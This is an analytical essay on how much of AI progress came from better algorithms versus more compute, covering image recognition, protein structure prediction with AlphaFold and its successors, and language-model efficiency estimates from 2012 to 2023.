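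Training compute is proportional to the number of passes times the compute per picture. AlexNet needed 90 passes at 0.77 billion FLOP for each picture it processed. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 4 passes at 0.39 billion. The first product is 69.3 and the second 1.56, so the compute-equivalent gain is 44x. The networks that held the efficiency record in between reached their gains in different ways:

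| Network | Gain from fewer passes | Gain from less compute per pass | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 11x | 0.38x | 4.3x |
| MobileNet v1 (2017) | 8.2x | 1.35x | 11x |
| ShuffleNet v1 (2017) | 3.8x | 5.5x | 21x |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 4.5x | 5.5x | 25x |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 22x | 2.0x | 44x |

A more accurate network can be less efficient to train. VGG-11's final accuracy was much higher than AlexNet's, but it needed 1.4 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy target.

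A 44-fold saving over seven years means the required compute halved every 16 months. Under Moore's law, taken as a doubling every two years, hardware would have become 11 times as efficient over the same period. The two gains multiply, so the cost of matching AlexNet would have fallen by a factor of about 480.

This comparison, in which software contributed more than hardware, leaves out the many additional chips that companies bought. Between 2012 and 2018, efficiency by this measure grew 25-fold, while training compute grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. Hernandez and Brown multiply the two to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute, an estimate they call speculative. Training compute accounts for about 18 of the doublings in that estimate, and better algorithms for fewer than 5.

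The 44x figure also depends on how it was measured. AlexNet had 99.6 percent of its final accuracy after 62 passes, and if its creators had stopped there, the gain would have been 30x. For every network except AlexNet, Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule that controls how quickly training adjusts the connections. This often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, equivalent to 16 to 32 months of progress at the rate they estimated. Other choices lower the figure. Nobody had tuned the later networks to reach AlexNet's level quickly, and the measure does not count accuracy that AlexNet could never have reached.

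Hernandez and Brown attribute the gain to five general techniques. Batch normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network at a steady scale, had cut compute 14-fold in its inventors' test. The others are residual connections, which let signals skip layers, sparser connections, better matching of the network's size to the target, and automated architecture search. Hernandez and Brown ran only a few ablations, and the separate estimates can't simply be multiplied, since even without residual connections the product would be more than 200x, far above the 44-fold saving.

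Architecture search, in which a program tries out many network designs, is the biggest complication in using this result to compare compute with researcher insight. EfficientNet relied on it heavily, but the 44x figure includes only the compute for EfficientNet's final run, not the search that found the design. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge this gap but don't estimate its size. At least part of the best-known efficiency gain in vision therefore came from experiment compute that the measurement leaves out.

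### Dividing the credit

Any measure based on a single target depends on which target the researcher picks. An old network can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so later algorithms look less impressive. A hard target may be out of reach for the old network at any budget. When Erdil and Besiroglu calculated halving times for different targets, the answer went from 7.7 months at 60 percent accuracy to 0.67 months at 88 percent. (These figures use "top-1" accuracy, which counts only the program's first guess.)

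They therefore fitted one model to 124 networks, using each network's published accuracy, date, dataset size and estimated training compute. They left out re-implementations, which can benefit from later software, and networks that came from architecture search. Apart from random noise, the model is:

accuracy = σ(*C*) × σ(*D*)

*C* = α₁ + α₂ × (year − 2012) + α₃ × log(compute)

*D* = β₁ + β₂ × (year − 2012) + β₃ × log(images)

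The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because the model multiplies the two results, a shortage of either compute or data can limit accuracy. The year terms represent improvements in algorithms, which act like extra compute in *C* and extra data in *D*. The best estimates are 0.159 for α₂ and 0.154 for α₃, so a year of algorithmic improvement adds as much to *C* as multiplying the training compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8.

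Erdil and Besiroglu refitted their model to many resampled versions of the data and estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halves every nine months. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 4 to 25 months. Over the seven years that Hernandez and Brown studied, halving every nine months implies a gain of about 650x, while the ends of the interval imply gains of about 2,000,000x and 10x. Hernandez and Brown's figure of 44x is within that range. The dataset is small, very different parameter values fit it almost equally well, and the model assumes a constant rate of progress since 2012.

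Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons why their estimate is shorter than 16 months. The first, that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, is persuasive. The second, that their method also captures better software libraries for running networks on chips, is less convincing. They estimated compute mainly from each network's design and training length, and a faster library changes neither.

Credit for progress in image recognition is hard to divide for the same reason as with SAT solvers, where much of the improvement required new software and new hardware together. The paper divides it using the Shapley value, which is the average of what each factor adds when algorithms, compute and data are changed one at a time, in each of the six possible orders.

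| Comparison | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | – |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34.1% | 40.9% | 25.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

Algorithms and compute are estimated to have contributed roughly equally overall, with algorithms more important in the early years and compute more important later. The decimals in these shares suggest far more precision than the method has, since the shares come from the same loosely constrained model and have no error ranges of their own. The finding that algorithms mostly saved compute, and much less data, also depends on that model.

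Forecasters still use this work. In a 2026 model of automated research, Tadepalli includes the nine-month figure among four estimates of efficiency progress. Others have used vision data to estimate returns to research.

### Convolutional networks against vision transformers

The last big change in vision architecture began in 2020 with the vision transformer. It cuts a picture into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another, so it builds in fewer assumptions about images than a convolutional network. On a simple reading of the bitter lesson, it should outperform convolutional networks once compute is plentiful. Within a few years, vision transformers had replaced convolutional networks at the top of many benchmarks.

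Many early comparisons were unfair because they set new transformers with modern training methods against convolutional networks from 2015. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), researchers updated an old convolutional network one design choice at a time. The result, ConvNeXt, competed well with transformers. *CoAtNet* (2021) had already combined the two approaches. Its largest hybrid reached 90.88 percent on ImageNet, compared with 90.45 percent for the leading vision transformer, and used about two-thirds as much computation.

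Smith, Brock and colleagues ran the more direct test in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023). They trained a family of convolutional networks called NFNets on about 4 billion labeled images, using up to 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips. The largest network reached 90.3 percent accuracy on ImageNet. They estimated that two vision transformers would have needed 120,000 and 130,000 core-hours on the same chips to reach 90.2 and 90.3 percent.

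That is nearly a tie, but chip-hours don't measure FLOP, and the NFNets were optimized for this chip. On the older TPU-v3, the convolutional network would apparently have needed about 250,000 hours (the paper prints "250", evidently missing a "k"), compared with 210,000 and 230,000 for the two transformers.

Smith and colleagues say their result "reinforces the bitter lesson", because compute and data matter most for any "sensibly designed" model. But sensible design depends on a lot of earlier research. NFNets drew on about a decade of work on convolutional networks after AlexNet, and every network in Hernandez and Brown's table of efficiency records is convolutional. The choice between two mature model families may matter little on ImageNet, even though the research that developed them saved a great deal of compute.

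Newer studies find larger differences on other tasks. In *nnFoundation*, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) compared designs at matched compute, then trained one convolutional network and one transformer on 2.1 million three-dimensional medical scans. The convolutional network did better at outlining organs and diseased tissue across 34 datasets. The transformer did better at tasks that depended on the whole scan, such as finding similar scans or writing a report. It also ranked first at classifying scans, though its lead over the best rival models was within the margin of error. Harsy and colleagues conclude that training at scale sharpens the differences between architectures.

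*Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) reports that a ConvNeXt consistently beat a vision transformer of similar size on chest X-rays when researchers retrained the whole network. The best retrained networks of this size also beat a 7-billion-parameter transformer whose main network researchers left unchanged. But the large transformer can still help train smaller networks. In *DINOv3* (2025), researchers distilled a 7-billion-parameter transformer into ConvNeXts, which then did much better than ordinary ConvNeXts at tasks that require a detailed map of the picture.

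Architecture also still affects how much compute is needed for models that combine vision with language. Many of these models pass each picture through a separate vision network, called an encoder, before the language model processes it. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) reports that a simpler design without an encoder needed 2.6 to 3.1 times as much compute as a design with one to reach the same average score on questions about pictures. At its historical growth rate, frontier training compute would increase by that factor in seven to ten months. A third design needed about the same compute as the one with an encoder.

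Even a fair comparison of two designs can give the wrong answer if it uses only one amount of compute. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) compares CLIP and MaMMUT, two ways of training models on pictures and text. CLIP does better in small runs, but MaMMUT overtakes it between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 20 to 200 times AlexNet's training compute. A laboratory limited to small runs would choose CLIP if it picked whichever design did better in them. It could do better by fitting a curve to runs of several sizes and extrapolating. When the researchers tested this method on larger, held-out runs, the predictions became more accurate as they added runs to the fit.

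## Protein structure prediction: a case where specialized design won

In image recognition, two different network designs performed almost equally well once both had enough compute and data. Protein structure prediction is a better candidate for a field where researchers' insight mattered more than the amount of compute and data. A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 standard types, which folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Reading the order of the amino acids is cheap, but working out one structure in a laboratory can take years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) notes that scientists had determined the structures of about 100,000 distinct proteins, compared with billions of known sequences. The system it describes, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, takes a sequence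 and predicts the position of every atom except the hydrogens.

The most direct brute-force approach would be to simulate the physics of folding. Jumper and colleagues describe this as intractable even for moderate-sized proteins, and accurate enough models of the physics are also hard to produce. Stanford's Folding@home project spread such simulations across a large network of computers. According to *Introduction to Bioinformatics* (2009), it covered timescales thousands to millions of times longer than earlier simulations of similar detail. But the project studied how proteins fold, so it wasn't really competing to predict their final shapes.

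### The biology and geometry in AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 learns from known structures, but its designers also built several facts about proteins into the network. The first is that amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to mutate together as proteins evolve, as *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* explains. To use this fact, the system searches databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences in a multiple sequence alignment before making a prediction. If positions 20 and 85 change together across hundreds of relatives, they are probably neighbors in the folded shape, even though they are far apart on the chain.

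The main part of the network, the Evoformer, works on two tables. One holds the alignment, and the other has an entry for every pair of amino acids, describing how the two are related in space. Each of the Evoformer's 48 blocks passes information between the tables. The blocks also use geometry. If amino acid A is 5 units from B, and B is 6 units from C, then A and C can't be more than 11 units apart, so the network updates the entry for A and C using the entries for the other two sides of the triangle. These "triangle updates" make the rule much easier to learn, though they don't enforce it.

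A second part, the structure module, turns the tables into atom positions. It treats each amino acid as a rigid piece that can move and rotate freely. The calculations give the same shape whichever way the whole protein is turned, so the network doesn't have to learn this from examples. The system then feeds its answer back through the network several times to refine it.

None of this specifies the structure of any particular protein. For instance, AlphaFold 2 has no formula for scoring hydrogen bonds and learns to build them from data. Its built-in knowledge is closer to the general assumptions in a convolutional network than to the hand-written formulas in old chess programs.

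### The 2020 contest and the ablations

In CASP, a contest held every two years, research groups predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. DeepMind's first AlphaFold won in 2018. In 2020, DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2, a completely different model, in CASP14. Its typical error in backbone position was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The runner-up's typical error was 2.8 ångströms.

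Jumper and colleagues trained the network on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips for about a week, plus four days of fine-tuning. Each pair of cores has a peak speed of roughly 123 trillion operations a second, so the training used at most 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a tenth of AlphaGo Zero's training compute. DeepMind trained five models for the contest and an earlier one to generate extra training examples, but even six full runs would have used less than half of AlphaGo Zero's total.

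Better data doesn't explain the win. The known structures were public, and several other teams used the large sequence database that AlphaFold 2 relied on. But the contest didn't hold compute or staff equal, so its results don't show how much of the gap was due to design alone. They also don't give a compute-equivalent gain, because nobody knows how much compute the older methods would have needed to match AlphaFold 2's accuracy, or whether they could have matched it.

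The paper's ablations show that the system's accuracy came from many components rather than any single one. The network used two kinds of triangle update, and versions with only one kind were still highly accurate, though less so than with both. Training on the system's own predictions also helped considerably. The team ran a trained network on about 350,000 sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of these and real structures.

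The alignments mattered a great deal, but only for some proteins. Removing one of two large sequence databases lowered average accuracy by 0.4 or 0.7 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the database, while removing both lowered it by 6.1. Accuracy barely changed for most proteins but fell by more than 20 points for a few. It was substantially lower for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives, and having more than 100 improved it little.

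### ESMFold: a language model in place of alignments

Meta's ESMFold (2022) replaced the alignments with a language model, ESM-2, which learned to fill in hidden amino acids in more than 65 million protein sequences, much as other language models fill in missing words. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues found in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (2024) that ESM-2 predicts structure from learned statistics about which parts of a sequence evolve together. Alignments supply the same kind of information, so ESMFold learns once, during training, much of what AlphaFold 2 retrieves through a database search for every protein.

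The version of ESM-2 in ESMFold has 3 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as AlphaFold 2. AI Business' *Meta challenges DeepMind with protein-folding AI model* reports that it took three weeks to develop. That time can't be compared directly with AlphaFold 2's 11 days because the hardware was different.

ESMFold also relies heavily on AlphaFold 2. It feeds the language model's output into a simplified Evoformer and a similar structure module, and its training data included around 13 million structures predicted by AlphaFold, according to *Structural Modeling of Nanobodies*. It therefore tests whether a large language model can replace alignments, but provides little evidence on whether general methods can replace the rest of AlphaFold 2's design.

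In *SimpleFold*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared both systems with one they built at Apple from general-purpose parts. The scores below measure how well the overall predicted shape matches the real one, where 1 is a perfect match. The times are for one prediction on an Nvidia H100 chip.

| System | Score, easier test (CAMEO22) | Score, harder test (CASP14) | Seconds, 256 amino acids | Seconds, 1,024 amino acids |
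|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 0.863 | 0.845 | 8.0 | 111.5 |
| ESMFold | 0.853 | 0.701 | 1.7 | 43.6 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | 0.837 | 0.720 | 37.2 | 111.4 |

ESMFold nearly matches AlphaFold 2 on the easier proteins, but on the harder ones its score falls about twice as far short of perfect as AlphaFold 2's. It is also three to five times as fast in this comparison. *Cutting-edge deep-learning based tools for metagenomic research* reports a larger speedup, of 10 to 100 times, probably because the times in the table leave out AlphaFold 2's database search. That speed made it practical to predict structures for hundreds of millions of proteins.

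In principle, ESMFold should do better on proteins with few known relatives, for which alignments provide little information, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence that it does. But in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026), Martin Steinegger, a computational biologist and one of AlphaFold 2's developers, says his team found the first ESMFold not especially good at unusual structures. *AlphaFold2 in biomedical research* notes that ESMFold's accuracy drops when a sequence is unfamiliar to the language model, and that it is less accurate than AlphaFold 2 on complexes of several chains. The difficulty with unfamiliar proteins makes sense if the language model has mostly memorized evolutionary patterns, because it too would need to have seen a protein's relatives.

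### How much of the design lasted

DeepMind itself removed some of the built-in knowledge when it developed AlphaFold 3, which extends prediction to complexes of proteins with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) replaced the structure module with a diffusion model, which starts from random atom positions and learns to remove the noise. It has no special treatment of rotation. The team had already found that removing most of the old module's complexity reduced AlphaFold 2's accuracy only modestly, and rules written for amino acids were awkward to extend to other molecules. This is close to Sutton's complaint that built-in knowledge makes a system harder to scale up.

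But AlphaFold 3 kept the table of pairs, and the 48 blocks that process it, largely unchanged. It processes alignments much more simply than before, yet is still less accurate for proteins with few relatives. So, at least in DeepMind's models, the elaborate geometry of the structure module turned out to be dispensable, but the evolutionary data and the processing of pairs did not.

SimpleFold goes much further, using only standard transformer blocks, with no alignments, table of pairs or triangle updates. It learns about rotation by training on randomly turned copies of each protein. Increasing its size from 100 million to 3 billion parameters raised its score on the harder test from 0.611 to 0.720. It also does well at generating the several shapes a flexible protein can take. Wang and colleagues say SimpleFold challenges the reliance on specialized designs.

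The challenge is weaker than it looks, since SimpleFold's score on the harder test is nearly twice as far from perfect as AlphaFold 2's. More importantly, SimpleFold learned mostly from the systems it is supposed to make unnecessary. Its largest version trained on about 160,000 experimental structures and more than 8 million structures predicted by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold. It also takes its input from ESM-2. As with other cases of distillation, the usual accounting leaves out the work that produced the teacher. SimpleFold shows that a general network can learn much of what AlphaFold 2 learned, but it doesn't show whether one could have done so in 2020 from the experimental structures alone. A fair test would train both designs on only those structures with equal compute.

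By SimpleFold's measurements, one pass through AlphaFold 2's network takes about 31 trillion FLOP for a protein of 256 amino acids, while a pass through the largest SimpleFold model takes 1.4 trillion, even though that model has 30 times as many parameters. SimpleFold makes up to 500 passes per prediction, which is why it isn't faster in the table. AlphaFold 2's triangle updates take a lot of compute. DeepMind's insight was mainly a substitute for data, because it let the network learn more from each scarce structure while using more compute per protein.

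Several newer systems keep the specialized design and scale it up. *SeedFold* (2025) identifies the size of the entries in the table of pairs as the main bottleneck and enlarges them. The November 2026 model in *Predicting protein structures at any folding stage from sequence* still uses blocks based on AlphaFold's.

The best evidence for scale comes from ESMFold2, which Biohub (2026), a research institute, released in May. Its language model trained on about 2.8 billion sequences. Biohub's *ESMC 6B* gives the training compute as 2.37 × 10²³ FLOP, more than 30 times the upper limit for one AlphaFold 2 run. According to Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian*, ESMFold2 correctly predicted 50 percent of antibody–antigen complexes without alignments, compared with 47 percent for AlphaFold 3 with them. Each figure has a margin of two points, so the result is close to a tie. Adding alignments raised ESMFold2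 to 53 percent, so the larger language model hadn't made alignments redundant.

Neurohive also reports that each doubling of the language model's training compute improves folding quality by about the same amount. Latent Space's *ESM*, an interview with the project's leader, Alex Rives, is subtitled "The Bitter Lesson is Coming for Proteins". But ESMFold2 still has a table of pairs and 48 folding layers. Its developers also improved the method as they increased the scale. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* reports that a 600-million-parameter model from the new family rivals the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2.

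The newest results favor more general systems. Tetra-1 Preview, which the start-up SimpleX released in November 2026, alternates between reasoning in words and generating protein structures. It beat AlphaFold 3 on unfamiliar structures and on complexes, according to *语言模型推理折叠蛋白质* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. It also beat IsoDDE, the proprietary successor that Isomorphic Labs (2026), a DeepMind spin-off, announced in February. If that holds up in wider use, AlphaFold's approach will have led for about six years.

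### When built-in knowledge pays

AlphaFold 2's 11 days of training were a small part of the work behind the result. *PDBe and PDBe‐KB* cites an estimate that reproducing the structures in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive AlphaFold 2 trained on, would cost around $19 billion. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, also credits decades of earlier statistical methods. DeepMind had already built an earlier system and entered it in the CASP prediction competition, and its researchers needed compute for the ablations and for whatever designs they abandoned. The 11 days therefore don't show how much compute DeepMind needed for the experiments that led to the design.

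The problem suited this sort of insight unusually well. Experimentally determined structures were scarce and expensive, so there was a lot to gain from building in geometry that a network would otherwise have to learn from them. This was also safe to do, since the rule about triangles holds for every protein. And CASP's blind tests gave the field a clear way to score predictions.

Like protein structure prediction, AI research has clear scores for some goals, such as training efficiency, but it lacks them for others, such as whether a model's judgment is sound. Language model developers have had far more text than biologists have had structures, which reduces the value of building assumptions into their models. They also know of no law of language as simple and reliable as the triangle rule.

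Perhaps the largest difference is how much compute a realistic test takes. DeepMind could test a change to AlphaFold 2 at full size in under two weeks on 64 chips, while developers of frontier language models have to rely on much smaller runs. The AlphaFold case is more encouraging for narrow engineering problems, such as making a small model train faster on given chips, where researchers can test every idea at full size.

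## Language models, 2012–2023: where a 22,000-fold efficiency gain came from

Researchers have mostly had to work backward from published results to measure how much the methods behind language models have improved. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate: between 2014 and 2023, better methods helped language models as much as 22,000 times more training compute would have. Later experiments suggest that most of this gain came from two changes, and that both became valuable largely because developers kept buying more compute.

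### Fitting a formula to 231 models

Ho and colleagues collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Each had a score on one of three standard collections of text, two of them from Wikipedia. The score is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word, so lower is better. They started from a formula that DeepMind researchers had published in 2022:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

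*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the amount of training text. *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the loss falls as the model and its training data grow.

Ho and colleagues then accounted for time, as Erdil and Besiroglu had for image recognition. They assumed that each year of better methods has the same effect as multiplying *N* and *D* by constant factors. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so multiplying the two factors gives the yearly growth in effective compute.

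Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of this model. Pooling the main ones, they estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halves every 7.5 months. Nine years contain 14.4 such halvings, which gives a gain of about 22,000x (2^14.4). The 95 percent interval for the halving time runs from 1.7 to 22.5 months. At the slow end, the gain over nine years would be only 28x. At the fast end it would be more than 10¹⁹x, though they are skeptical of such fast rates. Their preferred version of the model has a halving time of 6.1 months, which would give more than 200,000x.

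"Algorithmic progress in language models" describes the 22,000-fold gain as a naive extrapolation. No comparison in its data shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold, partly because nobody trained the early methods with huge amounts of compute. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, which accounts for about 20 of the 34 doublings in effective compute. Better methods account for the other 14 or so.

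The model also assumes that a better method saves the same share of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues tested versions in which the exponents α and β change over time, and these fitted the data almost as well. So the data can't show whether the gains were constant or grew with scale.

### Developers with different methods

The formula also assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods, which is clearly false. Whitfill (2025) argued in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this could badly distort the result, because developers decide how much to scale after seeing how good their methods are.

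If the best-funded laboratories had both the largest datasets and the best methods, the formula would attribute all of their models' advantage to the data. It would then overestimate how much data helps, so a year of better methods would look equivalent to less extra data than it really was, and the estimate of progress would be too low. The estimate would be too high if laboratories with better methods needed less data to stay ahead. Whitfill finds both scenarios plausible. In a simulation with true progress of 45 percent a year, the estimate was 16.5 percent when the correlation between dataset size and quality of methods was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5.

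There is some evidence that the estimate is too high. Controlled experiments, which vary the amount of data while keeping the method fixed, put β at around 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly effect divided by β, so a β nine times too small inflates the rate ninefold. At a ninth of the rate, the 22,000x gain would be about 3x.

Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the 3x figure is too tentative to adopt. The calculation ignores model size, and the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. For example, Ho and colleagues leave *E* out of their main fit, which by itself makes the fitted curve flatter. However, they report that including it hardly changes the halving time.

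Most later estimates of yearly progress are higher. Ho collected these estimates in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI. Their sources include work by Scher, a paper by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into a single capability scale.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, with updated data | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
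| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3x | 2x to 40x |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6x | 2x to 50x |
| The same, matching models directly | 10x | 2x to 400x |
| The same, simple regression | 20x | 7x to 40x |
| Scher | 20x | 2x to 200x |

The direct method estimates efficiency gains by finding newer models that match older ones with less compute, but its estimates can be badly wrong when few models are available. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would imply an efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, a year.

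Ho's own guess is that efficiency grows 10x a year, including improvements made after the main training run, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2x and 50x. But Ho finds such rates hard to believe. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10x a year the newer methods should be about a million times as efficient, and the two models' designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

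### Adding up the individual improvements

As a remedy, Whitfill suggests experiments in which researchers control the methods and the compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, does this by rebuilding old language models and testing the improvements directly.

The team began with ablations on a transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all versions could achieve.

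| Improvement | Gain on its own |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87x |
| A newer rule for adjusting the parameters (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.67x |
| Rotary encoding, a way of representing word positions | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU, a different neuron function | 1.17x |
| A simpler way of rescaling signals | 1.09x |
| Changes to how the size of training steps varies over the run | under 1.05x |

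The gains were even smaller in combination. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer" close to the original 2017 design by reverting four components at once. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version is 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured advantage was 1.33 times. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017. The predicted advantage was 21.7 times, and the measured one was 7.9 times.

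They attribute this to how well the parts of a design suit one another. They compare it to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. Removing one modern component from a modern network can therefore do more damage than the component's absence did in 2017. But the size of this effect is uncertain, because the figures of 1.33x and 7.9x come from curves fitted to many runs, while individual runs give 2.7x and 5.9x.

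Gundlach and colleagues took estimates for three other improvements from earlier research: up to 3x for better training data, about 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 2x for mixture-of-experts designs. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. Multiplying the three estimates by 7.9x gives about 76x, which leaves a factor of about 290 of the 22,000x unaccounted for.

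### Two lines with different slopes

All of those measurements used very small models, and an improvement can be modest in a small model but enormous in a large one. The change from LSTMs to transformers seems to be an example. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. A transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens directly and learn which ones matter.

Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. They subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss no model could avoid, from each model's loss and plotted the remainder against compute. On logarithmic axes, each type of model follows a straight line, but the transformer's is steeper. Ten times more compute reduces the transformer's remaining loss by about 19 percent and the LSTM's by about 14 percent.

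That small difference in slope builds up quickly. To match the improvement a transformer gets from 10 times more compute, an LSTM needs about 24 times more. Suppose that a transformer with 10¹⁶ FLOP matches an LSTM with 10¹⁷, a gain of 10x. With the measured slopes, the gain then grows as follows:

| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | LSTM's compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Compute-equivalent gain |
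|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁷ | 10x |
| 10¹⁸ | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 60x |
| 10²⁰ | 3.5 × 10²² | 350x |
| 10²² | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2,100x |

Both methods stay the same throughout this table, and the gain rises from 10x to 2,100x only because the training runs get bigger. If the lines were parallel, the gain would be 10x in every row. The lines for the modern and Retro Transformers are nearly parallel, so the improvements made to transformers after 2017 seem to save about the same share of compute at every size tested.

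The other scale-dependent change was a correction to advice on how to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most of any increase in compute into a larger model. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that developers should increase model size and training text about equally, and demonstrated this with a model named Chinchilla. Later studies traced the error to several causes, including the small size of the Kaplan team's experiments.

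For a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Kaplan's rule calls for about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens of text. The Chinchilla formula that Gundlach and colleagues use calls for about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. By their calculation, the second choice is equivalent to having 3.7x as much compute. The gain is only about 1.2x at 10²⁰ FLOP, but about 18x at 10²⁴. These figures assume that developers switched from Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla formula, and for many models nobody outside the companies knows whether they did.

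### From tiny models to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. The largest runs used far more, about 10²⁵ FLOP by Ho and colleagues' estimate.

| Source of the gain | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352x | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7x | 16% |
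| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | 3,360x | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, each share is a fraction of the logarithm of the total gain. A tenfold gain therefore counts for twice as much as a gain of about 3.2x. Measured this way, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent of the total.

The first version of the paper gave a total of 6,930x, and the abstract for ICML, a machine learning conference, still has that figure. Many commentaries also rely on the first version. Some quote a gain of just over 20,000x, which is the first version's extrapolation to about 2025 and is unrelated to Ho and colleagues' 22,000x.

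The 88 percent is the share of the gain that comes from scale-dependent changes. A smaller share would have disappeared if compute had stopped growing, because a transformer beats an LSTM at small scale too. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports, using the first version's numbers, that the gain from 2017 to 2025 would have been 155x with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with 21,400x at the compute developers actually used. On a logarithmic scale, 155x is about half of the total.

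Over the same 11 years, the gap between Gundlach and colleagues' estimate and Ho and colleagues' is about 60-fold, rather than the 6.5-fold that Gundlach and colleagues report. They compare their total of 3,360x, for 2012 to 2023, with Ho and colleagues' 22,000x, which covers only nine years. Their total comes to 2.1x a year, while Ho and colleagues' comes to about 3x a year, which would give nearly 200,000x over 11 years. Given the uncertainty in both estimates, the larger gap doesn't rule out Gundlach and colleagues' explanation, but the numbers don't match as well as they suggest.

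The two studies also disagree about the transformer. Ho and colleagues estimated its gain at 8.4x with 10²² FLOP, far below the hundreds that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate. Ho and colleagues' estimate may be lower partly because the transformer's growing advantage can be counted in their model as an effect of time. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at 77x for the compute that developers used in 2017. This is close to an independent result from Hernandez and Brown, who found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute.

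### Progress compared with what?

Because efficiency gains depend on scale, even the direction of measured progress depends on the baseline. A hypothetical developer trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year, using the same design but about four times as much compute each time. Measured against LSTMs, the developer's methods become 63 percent more efficient every year, because the transformer's lead grows with compute. Measured against ordinary "dense" transformers, which use the whole network for every token, the methods stay twice as efficient every year, so progress is zero.

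Both measurements are correct. The comparison with LSTMs shows how much compute the developer saves by not using an abandoned design, while the comparison with dense transformers shows whether the developer has found anything new. Forecasting what more research will achieve requires the second comparison, but studies that follow progress from 2012 onward mostly provide the first.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

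The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs, and the largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ FLOP. In the essay for Epoch AI, Ho objects that the study is "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude. According to the fitted lines, an LSTM would need more than 10²⁵ FLOP to match the 2023 transformer. That is about eight orders of magnitude more than the largest LSTM run used, and nobody knows whether the LSTM's line stays straight that far.

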